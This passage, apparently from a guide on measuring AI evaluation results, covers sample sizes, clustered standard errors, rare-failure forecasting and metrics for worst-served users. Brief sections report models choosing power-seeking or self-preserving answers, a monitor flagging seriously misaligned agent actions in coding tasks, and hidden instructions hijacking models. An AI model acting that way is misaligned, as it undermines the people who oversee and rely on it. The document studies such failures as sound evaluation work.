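People often don't do what they say they will. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026) tested whether language models allow for this. In a repeated game, 42 people at a Chinese university could talk to an AI agent before deciding whether to cooperate with it. Eight models then predicted each decision from the earlier decisions, with or without the latest conversation.

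| Rounds in which the person stated a decision | Accuracy without the conversation | Accuracy with the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Person did what they said | 76% | 95% |
| Person did something else | 65% | 17% |
| All | 73% | 74% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the models' predictions improved for people who kept their word and worsened for people who broke it. The models had come to rely too much on what people said. In a game, this fault loses a few points. A simulated patient with the same fault would agree to see a doctor and then go, so a test using that patient would miss everyone who agrees but stays at home. The study measured predictions rather than simulated conversations, so this effect still needs to be tested directly.

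Testers can improve simulators by comparing them with real users. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of their conversations, and the correlation between its results and those of real users rose by more than 20 points on new questions. Seshadri and colleagues found that instructing simulated users to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups that the simulations had represented worst. Both methods need data from real people, and a simulator adjusted to match American students may be no better at representing a Hausa speaker in Kano.

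A tester can use simulated users to search cheaply for possible failures, then recruit people from the affected group to measure how often those failures happen. If the simulated and human results agree on a sample of tasks, the tester can reasonably use the simulator in place of people from that group on similar tasks. If they disagree, the tester should report the human results.

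## How many people a test of rare failures needs

Recruiting people is usually the most expensive part of a test, so a tester needs to know how few will be enough. Biometric testers use two rules of thumb, one for tests with no failures and one for tests with some. Both assume every attempt is independent, so their numbers are minimums, and often far too low.

### The rules of 3 and 30

Suppose a system fails with probability p on every attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in N attempts is (1 − p)^N. A tester who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%. At the boundary:

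(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/N

After 300 attempts without an error, for example, Mansfield and Wayman use the rule of 3 to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is 1% or less.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this reasoning to a 1983 medical paper and applies it to safety benchmarks. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a clean result, meaning no failures, is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%. But a model that fails on 0.1% of such requests would get a clean result 59% of the time, and a model that fails on 0.05% would get one 77% of the time, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two.

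For tests that do produce errors, the speaker recognition researcher George Doddington proposed the rule of 30. To be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one, a tester needs at least 30 errors. This is because a count of k rare, independent errors has a standard deviation of about √k, and 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. With 30 errors, the margin is 1.645 × √30 ÷ 30, or about 30%. If 3,000 independent attempts produce 30 errors, the true rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. A margin of 50% requires only 11 errors, but a margin of 10% requires about 260.

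The number of people a test needs depends on the expected error rate. Suppose a group makes up 2% of users and the system fails on 1% of their attempts. To see 30 failures, the tester needs 30 ÷ 0.01 = 3,000 members making one attempt each. The tester would have to draw 3,000 ÷ 0.02 = 150,000 people at random from all users to find that many members.

### Testing more people from a small group

If a single question identifies members of the group, such as whether somebody speaks Hausa at home, the tester can ask 150,000 people that question and give the full test only to those who say yes. Community groups and clinics can find members faster, though the people they know may not be typical.

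The tester then weights each group's result by its share of users, as in the earlier example of people with tremors. With two groups, the standard error of the weighted rate, meaning its typical distance from the true rate, is:

√(w₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here w is a group's share of users, p is the AI's failure rate for that group, and n is the number of group members in the test. Suppose the AI fails 1% of the time for the small group and 0.5% of the time for everyone else, and the tester can test at most 6,000 people.

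| People in the test | Standard error, small group | Standard error, all users |
|---|---|---|
| Random: 120 members, 5,880 others | 0.91 points | 0.09 points |
| Oversampled: 3,000 members, 3,000 others | 0.18 points | 0.13 points |

The random sample would typically contain one failure from the small group, which gives almost no information about that group's failure rate. Oversampling the group makes the estimate of its rate five times as precise and the estimate of the overall rate only moderately less precise.

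Testers can oversample stored conversations too. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied whether people stop using a chatbot after it refuses a request. Refusals are rare in ordinary traffic, so for each model, Kireyev took tens of thousands of conversations that a moderation program had marked as at least slightly risky. The results describe those conversations rather than typical ones.

Testers can oversample a group only if they can recognise its members beforehand. If they don't know which trait causes the failures, they have to find the affected people by testing them, preferably several times each. Both rules of thumb are inaccurate with repeated attempts per person.

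### Why 10,000 conversations can be worth 880

Mansfield and Wayman call the rules over-optimistic because people differ in how often a system fails them. Ten attempts by each of 100 people are not equivalent to one attempt by each of 1,000. If the system fails one of the 100 on all ten attempts, those ten failures reveal only one person it fails.

Suppose a chatbot fails in 30% of conversations with 5% of its users and in about 0.53% of conversations with the rest, for an average of 2%. A tester asks six people to hold 50 conversations each and sees no failures in 300. By the rule of 3, the failure rate should be at most 1%. If the conversations were independent, a chatbot with a 2% failure rate would show no failures in only about one in 430 such tests. When six people hold the 300 conversations, this chatbot shows no failures in 15% of tests, mostly because the six are likely to include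 nobody from the badly served 5%.

Mansfield and Wayman give a formula for the variance of a measured false non-match rate, which works for any failure rate:

V = σ²/n + (ρ(1 − ρ) − σ²)/(mn)

- V is the variance of the measured rate, and its square root is the standard error.
- n is the number of people.
- m is the number of independent attempts each person makes.
- ρ is the true failure rate, averaged over people.
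- σ² is the variance of people's own failure rates, meaning the average squared distance between a person's rate and ρ.

The term σ²/n comes from which people happen to take part, and only recruiting more people reduces it. The other term comes from chance in each person's attempts. An attempt by someone with failure rate p has variance p(1 − p), which averages ρ(1 − ρ) − σ² over everyone.

If everyone has the same failure rate, σ² is zero and V is ρ(1 − ρ)/(mn), the same as if every attempt came from a new person. If each person either always fails or never does, σ² is ρ(1 − ρ) and V is ρ(1 − ρ)/n, so repeated attempts by the same person do not reduce V.

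Now suppose 200 people hold 50 conversations each with the chatbot above:

σ² = 0.05 × (0.30 − 0.02)² + 0.95 × (0.0053 − 0.02)² = 0.00413

V = 0.00413/200 + (0.0196 − 0.00413)/10,000 = 0.0000222

The standard error is the square root of V, about 0.47 percentage points. If the 10,000 conversations were independent, it would be √(0.0196/10,000), or 0.14 points. About 880 independent conversations would be enough for a standard error of 0.47 points.

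The 200 people should include about ten from the badly served 5%, but could easily include seven or 13. The measured failure rate would be about 1.6% with seven and 2.4% with 13, however many conversations each person held. Sampling more people would reduce this variation far more than collecting more conversations from each person.

| People | Conversations each | Standard error | Equivalent independent conversations |
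|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 0.47 points | 880 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.46 points | 920 |
| 400 | 25 | 0.34 points | 1,650 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.24 points | 3,450 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.14 points | 10,000 |

The rule of 30 greatly understates the margin of error here. The 200 people would produce about 200 failures, so under the rule the true rate should be within 12% of the measured one. The real margin is 39%, which is wider than the rule gives for only 30 failures.

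Repeated attempts can still be worth collecting, because asking someone to try again takes much less effort than recruiting somebody new. Mansfield and Wayman estimate that the effort of getting one attempt from each of 240 volunteers would be enough to get six from each of 200. For the chatbot above, the standard error would be 0.58 points with the 200 volunteers and 0.90 with the 240. They advise recruiting as many people as is practical, then collecting enough attempts from each to satisfy the rule of 3 or the rule of 30. Spreading each person's attempts over different days makes them less alike.

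### Resampling by person

A tester does not know σ² in advance but can estimate the standard error from the results. If everyone makes the same number of attempts, the estimate is the standard deviation of the individual people's failure rates divided by √n. This calculation treats each person as one observation, so it includes both sources of luck.

With rare failures, an interval calculated this way can extend below zero, which is impossible. Mansfield and Wayman recommend the bootstrap for such cases. For the 200 chatbot users, it works like this:

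1. Draw 200 people at random from the 200, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the conversations of each person drawn, and calculate the failure rate.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the rates. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval.

Mansfield and Wayman's version also redraws each person's attempts, which makes little difference when everyone has made 50. Redrawing single conversations from the pool of 10,000 would scatter each badly served person's failures and produce the false precision of 0.14 points again.

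Resampling can only reuse the people in the test. Suppose the tester had recruited 20 people for 500 conversations each. There is a 36% chance that none of them would belong to the badly served 5%. If none did, the measured rate would be about 0.5%, and resampling by person would give an interval of roughly 0.4% to 0.7%, far below the true 2%.

### Clustered errors in AI evaluations

Benchmark questions also come in groups. A reading test may ask 16 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get many of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard correction from the social sciences to language models. It starts from the ordinary standard error (SE) and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, or cluster:

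Clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/N²) × sum over pairs of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

N is the number of questions, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions in the same cluster, and s̄ is the average score. The sum counts each pair in both orders. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

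| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 2,900 |

Because these clusters are passages and problems rather than people, the corrected error estimates how much the score might change with other passages, but not with other users.

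The size of the correction depends on how alike the results within a cluster are. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. For the chatbot users it is σ²/(ρ(1 − ρ)), or 0.21. With m observations per cluster, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

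For 50 conversations per person this is 11.3, and 10,000 ÷ 11.3 is again about 880. Real studies vary widely. *AMEL* (2026), which tested whether earlier messages bias a model's judgments, reported this correction for its 8,387 observations. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), which studied how people perceive gender in chatbots' replies, planned for 1,060 participants to do five rounds each. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small model on arithmetic problems, many of them versions of the same template.

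| Study | Cluster | Observations per cluster | ICC | Total observations | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AMEL* | Test item | 133 | 0.066 | 8,387 | 870 |
| *A Cracked Mirror* | Person | 5 | 0.011 | 5,300 | 5,100 |
| Qiu | Problem template | 10 | 0.74 | 100 | 13 |

Even a weak correlation within clusters greatly reduces the effective sample size when clusters are large, as in *AMEL*. In *A Cracked Mirror*, people's answers varied so much from round to round that five rounds with one person were almost as informative as one round with each of five people. This may not hold for chatbot failures, which may depend much more on who is asking.

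Qiu also checked how well the corrections work. When 100 problems came from only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. Resampling by repository did worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. Its intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and 0% with one, since resampling a single repository produces no variation. When Qiu instead estimated the ICC from separate pilot data and widened the intervals accordingly, they contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the tests with concentrated sources. A tester who can recruit only a few users could use the ICC from an earlier, larger test, if it included similar people.

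Correcting for clustering can be unnecessary even when the design effect is large. Qiu grouped 500 mathematics problems by subject and difficulty, and the formula predicted a much larger error if the mix of groups changed from test to test. But when every test used the same mix, ordinary intervals were wide enough. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) corrected for 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, an exam with 12,032 questions, and some neighbouring models in the top ten became too close to rank. That correction is right for comparing models' ability on subjects in general, but too cautious for a buyer who cares about exactly those 14. Testers nearly always want to draw conclusions about people who were not in the test, so correcting for clustering by user is usually right.

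Most evaluations still omit this correction. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that researchers rarely performed statistical tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, reports that 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026) states that researchers typically report ordinary standard errors, and offers free software for computing clustered ones.

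Kireyev's study of refusals is an exception because it clusters by user, which more than doubled the width of the interval for GPT-3.5-turbo. Almost 30,000 conversations with that model gave a 95% interval from −5.9 to +22.2 percentage points for the effect of a refusal on whether the user wrote again. Treating conversations as independent would have given an interval at most 12 points wide, because the main results leave out any model whose interval, calculated that way, was wider. Kireyev identified users by a scrambled form of their internet address, so people who share a connection may be counted as one user. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection, has no user identifiers, so nobody can cluster its conversations by user.

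### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Some failures are too rare to count. Under the rule of 30, for example, measuring a false match rate of one in a million takes 30 million comparisons. Comparing everyone with everyone else reduces the number of people needed, since 7,750 people form about 30 million pairs. But these pairs are not independent, and in the worst case they count as only 7,750 comparisons under Mansfield and Wayman's formula.

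ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* (2024) describes how to estimate false match rates from fewer comparisons. It uses extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a tsunami larger than any on record. The tester uses the scores of strangers who nearly matched to measure how quickly scores become rarer as they rise, then extends that trend to the threshold.

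The standard describes two versions. One divides the scores into blocks and fits a curve to the highest few in each, typically between one and five. The other fits a curve, called a generalised Pareto distribution, to all scores above a cut-off μ:

FMR(T) = (share of scores above μ) × (1 + ξ(T − μ)/s)^(−1/ξ)

T is the system's threshold, s sets how far the scores spread above μ, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. When ξ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−(T − μ)/s). Testers choose a μ near which the estimate of ξ is stable, then plot the fitted curve against the real scores to check the fit. They must also report a confidence interval.

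The interval matters because small changes in ξ have large effects on the estimated false match rate. In a made-up example, 100 of 100,000 comparisons score above 0.50, s is 0.03 and the threshold is 0.80. The estimated rate is one in 22 million if ξ is 0 and one in a million if ξ is 0.1. With only 100 scores, these two values can't be distinguished reliably.

A chatbot's reply normally just passes or fails, which leaves no near misses to extrapolate from. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a substitute. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. A query that produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 answers would pass almost any ordinary test, but it is closer to failing than one that does so once in a billion. Their forecast has four steps:

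1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the worst of n future queries, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back into a probability.

In a made-up example, the elicitation probability is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities have exponents of −6 and −4, so the exponent has shrunk in size by a third. The straight line implies that it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then produce the behaviour about once in 460 answers, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

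Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst case among 90,000 queries, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low, which is the dangerous direction. The average miss was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that were not within a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of thousands on average, though mostly on very small probabilities.

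They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different instructions. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the more useful cases where no instruction in the sample had made the model prefer such an answer.

Most of the misuse forecasts used the probability of one fixed sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a model steered towards harmful replies, much as a tester oversamples a small group of users. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events, and the forecasts could also use these estimates.

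### When the missing users are a different population

Both kinds of extrapolation assume that future cases come from the same population as the test data. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the mix of queries changes, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in volume. A company that tests 1,000 queries and then answers a billion would be extrapolating over a millionfold increase.

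Identical twins show how large the error can be. If a test of face recognition includes no twins, strangers' scores may fit the curve perfectly and give a false match rate of one in 22 million. Yet leading algorithms mistake one identical twin for the other almost every time, because twins' scores form a separate peak rather than extending the strangers' curve. A tester will see this peak only if the data include some twins. ISO/IEC warns that relatives can produce such a peak, and allows testers to analyse groups separately by kinship, occupation or health.

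A sample of chatbot users can miss a rare group in the same way. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 users would include none of them about half the time. A forecast from such a sample would describe only how the chatbot treats other users. If the chatbot behaves badly only when it detects a delusion, the sampled messages may all have elicitation probabilities close to zero, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

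A larger sample helps only if the recruitment method doesn't keep leaving the same people out. Mansfield and Wayman warn that beyond some size, bias in who volunteers causes more error than the limited number of volunteers does. At that point the tester should spend the money on finding the missing people. A few of them may be enough to reveal a serious problem. If a chatbot fails 30% of the time for people with a particular condition, one conversation with each of nine such people has a 96% chance of producing at least one failure.

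## Measures for reporting the worst-served users

A tester who has recruited enough people must still decide which numbers to publish. An average hides poor results for a small number of users. Measures of inequality between groups, such as the Gini coefficient, can reveal these users only if they belong to the same labelled group, and even then don't show how often the system fails them. Five other measures describe the worst results directly.

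The example chatbot from the discussion of sample size fails in 30% of conversations with 5% of its users and in about 0.53% of conversations with everyone else, so its average failure rate is 2%.

### Five measures

Let pᵢ be the failure rate of user i, meaning the share of that user's conversations in which the chatbot fails, and let n be the number of users.

| Measure | Formula | Value for this chatbot |
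|---|---|---|
| Worst-group error | Highest group average of pᵢ | 2% to 30%, depending on the groups |
| Error at percentile q | Smallest rate r for which at least q% of users have pᵢ ≤ r | 0.53% at the 95th percentile, 30% at the 96th |
| Mean over the worst-served share α | Sum of the αn highest pᵢ ÷ αn | 30% for the worst 5%, 15% for the worst 10% |
| Share above a tolerable rate t | Number of users with pᵢ > t ÷ n | 5% of users, if t is 5% |
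| Worst of k answers | Lowest score among k answers to a question, averaged over questions | At least one failure in ten answers: 9.7% |

Worst-group error is the only one of these measures that identifies the people affected, which helps whoever has to fix the problem. But its value depends on which labels the tester has. It is 30% if a label picks out exactly the badly served 5%. It is about 15% if the tester knows only users' ages and the badly served all belong to the tenth of users who are over 70. It is 2% if the tester knows only users' sex and the badly served are spread evenly between men and women. A developer can lower the figure by merging a badly served group into a larger one or by declaring it too small to report. Defining the groups before the test, as ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires, makes this harder.

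A percentile needs no labels and is easy to explain, since 99 users in 100 have a failure rate no higher than the one at the 99th percentile. But it doesn't show how high the failure rates are beyond that point. The 95th percentile would still be 0.53% if the chatbot failed the other 5% of users every time. A developer who chooses the percentile after the test can report the 95th if the 96th looks worse. If the percentile is known beforehand, the developer has little reason to improve the chatbot for users beyond it.

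Averaging over the worst-served share of users avoids this problem, because every failure those users experience counts. Economists call this measure conditional value at risk (CVaR) and use it for the average loss in, for example, the worst 5% of cases. The average can be the same for a moderate problem that affects many people and a severe one that affects a few. The result for the worst-served 5% is 30% if all of them have a failure rate of 30%, but also if a fifth of them have a rate of 100% and the rest 12.5%. A developer can also lower the figure by averaging over a larger share of users. For this chatbot, it falls to 8% for the worst-served 20%.

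The share of users whose failure rate exceeds a tolerable limit converts directly into a number of people. If the chatbot fails 5% of its ten million users more than 5% of the time, that is 500,000 people. However, with a 5% limit, the share falls when a developer reduces a user's failure rate from 6% to 4%, but not from 90% to 10%. The chatbot's developer could also make the share zero by setting the limit at 35%.

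Publishing a curve that shows the share of users above every possible limit removes that choice. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) plots a similar curve for questions, showing the share that a model answers with at least a given reliability, and proves that the area under it equals the model's average score. Likewise, the area under the curve of users' failure rates equals the average failure rate. All users are above any limit below 0.53%, and 5% are above any limit from there to 30%, so the area is 100% × 0.53% + 5% × (30% − 0.53%), or 2%. Two chatbots with the same average have the same area, but the one that serves a few people badly has a curve with a long, low tail.

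The choice of pass mark can also change how models compare. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, ranks models by the share of tasks they pass on all three tries, with a pass mark of 0.75. Moving the mark to 0.70 or 0.80 barely changed the ranking, but moving it to 0.90 reversed the order of about one in eight pairs of models.

Worst of k belongs to a different kind of test, in which the tester asks one question several times. If answers simply pass or fail, and c of N recorded answers passed, the estimated chance of at least one failure in k answers is:

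1 − C(c, k)/C(N, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from c. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for at least one success and shows that it is right on average. The 9.7% for the chatbot assumes that each user asks one question ten times, with the same chance of failure each time. A developer can lower this figure by making the chatbot give the same answer every time a question is repeated. At least one failure in ten would then be no more likely than a failure in one, so the figure would fall to 2%, but users who get a wrong answer would get it all ten times.

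All five measures also improve when badly served users give up and leave, so testers should count everyone who tried to use the chatbot, as the generalised false reject rate does.

### An update on which the measures disagree

Suppose the developer releases an update that solves the problem for three fifths of the badly served users. For the other two fifths, who are 2% of all users, the failure rate rises from 30% to 85%. Everyone else now has a failure rate of 0.3%.

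| Measure | Old version | New version | Better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0% | 2.0% | Neither |
| Worst-group error, with a label for the original 5% | 30% | 34% | Old |
| 97th percentile | 30% | 0.3% | New |
| 99th percentile | 30% | 85% | Old |
| Mean over the worst-served 5% | 30% | 34% | Old |
| Share of users above 5% | 5% | 2% | New |
| At least one failure in ten answers | 9.7% | 4.9% | New |

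The right choice depends on the consequences of a failure. If the chatbot helps people fill in forms, someone it fails 30% of the time may already have stopped relying on it, so the update helps 3% of users and does little harm to the other 2%. If a failure means dangerous medical advice, every failure matters, and the update nearly triples the number of failures for 2% of users.

Two measures together describe most of how the worst-served users fare. The share of users whose error rate exceeds a tolerable level shows how common serious problems are, and the mean error rate among the worst-served 5% shows how severe they are. Testers who have useful group labels should also report worst-group error, because the other two measures don't identify who needs help.

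### Users who only look badly served

These calculations use each user's true failure rate. A real tester might have only ten conversations per user, so the worst users' results would partly reflect bad luck.

Suppose another chatbot fails in 2% of conversations for each of its 1,000 users. After ten conversations each, about 817 users will have had no failures, 167 will have had one and 16 will have had two or more. The 50 users with the highest observed failure rates are those 16 and 34 of those with one failure. Their average observed rate is about 13%, although the true rate is 2% for every user. These data would also put 18% of users above a limit of 5%, because one failure in ten conversations is a rate of 10%.

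The remedy is to choose the worst-served users based on half of each user's conversations and measure their failure rate on the other half. Bad luck in the first five conversations does not carry over to the next five, so the chosen users would average a 2% failure rate, which is the correct figure. The table shows the results of both methods for this chatbot and for the one that badly serves 5% of its users.

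| Mean over the worst-served 5% | True value | Same ten conversations for choosing and measuring | Five for choosing, five for measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a rate of 2% | 2% | 13% | 2% |
| 5% have a rate of 30%, the rest 0.53% | 30% | 31% | 21% |

Splitting the data gives too low a figure in the second row because, with only five conversations to go on, the tester misses about a third of the badly served users and picks better-served ones instead. On average, using the same data twice overestimates the true figure and splitting underestimates it, so a tester can publish both results as a range. With 50 conversations per user, split into halves of 25, the estimate from splitting would rise to almost 30%.

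The error grows as the tail gets narrower. In the second row, the ten users with the worst measured results would appear to have a failure rate of about 50%, though none has a true rate above 30%. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data. The halves should come from different days, because otherwise one bad evening could raise a person's failure rate both in the half used to select the worst-served users and in the half used to measure their failure rate.

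### What repeated answers measure

Worst of k is now an established measure in medical testing. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) had a model answer 60 of its 2,069 cases ten times each and averaged the lowest score among k of those answers. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) also has a worst-case test. OpenAI built the benchmark with 262 doctors, and it contains 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60 on average. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that performance dropped by a third in the worst case, which would lower a score of 0.60 to 0.40.

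Reports on HealthBench's successors have tended to go back to reporting averages. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which uses 610 of the HealthBench conversations about mental health, publishes an average and a 95% interval for each model. *InclusionMed* (2026) publishes an average for HealthBench Professional, a newer version for clinicians' tasks. It also runs each case in CHI-Bench, a different healthcare test, three times and averages the results. The average is therefore the same whether three cases each succeed once or one case succeeds every time and the other two always fail. Outside medicine, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers on AI agents report only the success rate on a single try, and too often estimate it from one run.

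The clearest recent test of consistency is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repeated try, the five averaged 85.8%, which means each gave at least one wrong answer in about 19 families, on average. For the weakest model, the gap between getting a family right at least once and getting it right every time was 80 percentage points.

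Part of the drop from 97% to 86% comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, independently, does this only 89% of the time. The scores also don't represent easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries, much as a tester selects the users whose results look worst. This helps find weaknesses, but it makes the failure rate higher than it would be on easy questions chosen at random.

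Models can rank differently on consistency than on accuracy. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested AI agents on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth for success on a single try (58.3%) but second for the estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row (46.9%). Kimi-K3 completed the largest share of tasks at least once (93.9%), but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was only 17.6%.

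Astra's two scores are close because its failures are concentrated: it completes nearly half the tasks almost every time and usually fails the rest. If it had a 58.3% chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. An employer can benefit from this pattern by giving Astra the tasks it does reliably. The same pattern across users would be harmful, because a chatbot would fail the same people every time and they can't change who they are.

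### Why consistency is not coverage

A tester who averages consistency over users can therefore reward a chatbot for concentrating its failures on fewer users. The three chatbots below all have an average failure rate of 2%. Each user asks one question repeatedly, and the table gives the share of users who get a good answer every time.

| Who the failures affect | Four answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
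| Everyone has a rate of 2% | 92% | 67% |
| 5% have a rate of 30%, the rest 0.53% | 94% | 85% |
| 2% always fail, the rest never do | 98% | 98% |

The chatbot that always fails the same 2% of users scores best on this measure, because everyone else gets perfectly consistent service. The measure is still right for someone who runs the same task every night and wants to know how often it will fail at least once. But repeating a question shows only how much the answers vary for one way of asking it, and a user who asks differently may have a different failure rate.

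*AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, treats repeated runs of one task as if they were different users. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, *AgentWorld* calculates a figure of 2.2% and describes it as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But 2.2% is the chance that eight runs picked from those ten are all successes. If eight users each had an 80% chance of success, the chance that all eight would succeed is 0.8⁸, or 17%. Ten runs of one task give no reason to think that each user would have an 80% chance.

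A benchmark could measure some coverage by having different people write the variants in a family. If a Hausa speaker, a child and somebody with aphasia each asked the question about the coffee mugs in their own words, a model would have to understand all three to pass.

### Results from users and system cards

A high average satisfaction rating can hide common failures as well as rare ones. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked students to report on their ChatGPT conversations over two weeks. The 194 usable reports came from 25 students, who gave an average rating of 4.19 out of 5. Yet in 45 of the conversations (23%), the student's rating or comments indicated that they had not got what they wanted. Students gave a 1 or 2 to only 12 conversations, so at least 33 of the 45 failures received a 3 or higher. One student gave a conversation a 4 even though they reported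 that about 10% of the information was wrong.

The 23% is a share of conversations, not students, and the paper does not report how many failures each student had. The students also chose which conversations to report, so the rate may not match their ordinary use. Each student submitted about eight reports, so a ranking of the worst-served students would depend a lot on luck. The same method could produce every user-level measure above if it used more people and randomly chosen conversations.

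Public rankings of chatbots usually break results down by topic, if at all. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, and the ranking of models changed from topic to topic. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people give more weight to the topics they care about. This helps somebody who mostly wants recipes, but it doesn't show how well a model serves a particular group of users. A model can be good at recipes and still misread a request for one in Nigerian English.

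Safety tests for vulnerable people do not always break down results by group. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on high-risk mental health conversations, does not report results by demographic group or ethnicity.

AI companies publish their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's cards contain some results by user group. The GPT-5.2 card, for example, has sections on bias and on performance in different languages. In August 2026, OpenAI published its first tests specifically for users under 18.

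OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats these tests in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI ran the tests on especially difficult conversations with its protections for minors switched on, and warns that the scores do not estimate how often failures happen in normal use. The tests also cannot measure what happens when the system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult and does not apply those protections.

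Other results in the card use units that make it hard to tell how many people a failure affects:

- For long simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. If 1% of messages broke the rules and each conversation contained 20 of them, anywhere from 1% to 20% of conversations could contain a violation.
- In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's actions as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 34 could have affected 34 employees or only a few, and the difference matters if some people's way of giving instructions makes the model overstep.
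- For HealthBench and three variants, the card gives averages adjusted for the length of the answers, from 36.6 to 95.5 out of 100, but no worst-of-k scores.

OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts when it reports on attacks. In an outside test of whether hidden instructions could hijack the model, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A patient who asks about the same symptom every day also has many chances to get a bad answer, so it would be useful for the health section to report how often at least one of several answers is bad.

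### A model results table

The table below uses invented numbers to show how a developer could report two tests of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The capability test checks whether people get a correct answer to a question about their own medicines. The alignment test checks whether the chatbot encourages anyone to stop taking a prescribed medicine against medical advice. It uses simulated users because the test could endanger real ones.

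| | Capability test | Alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 people chosen at random from a pharmacy's customers | 500 simulated users, based on interviews with patients |
| Groups not covered | Under-18s, people who do not write in English | The same groups |
| Could not start | 20 people | Not applicable |
| Conversations | 19,600 (20 per user) | 10,000 (20 per user) |
| Removed before scoring | 40, because of a network fault | None |
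| Refusals and missing answers | 196, counted as failures | 300, counted as passes |
| Failure rate, answered conversations | 2.0% | 0.5% |
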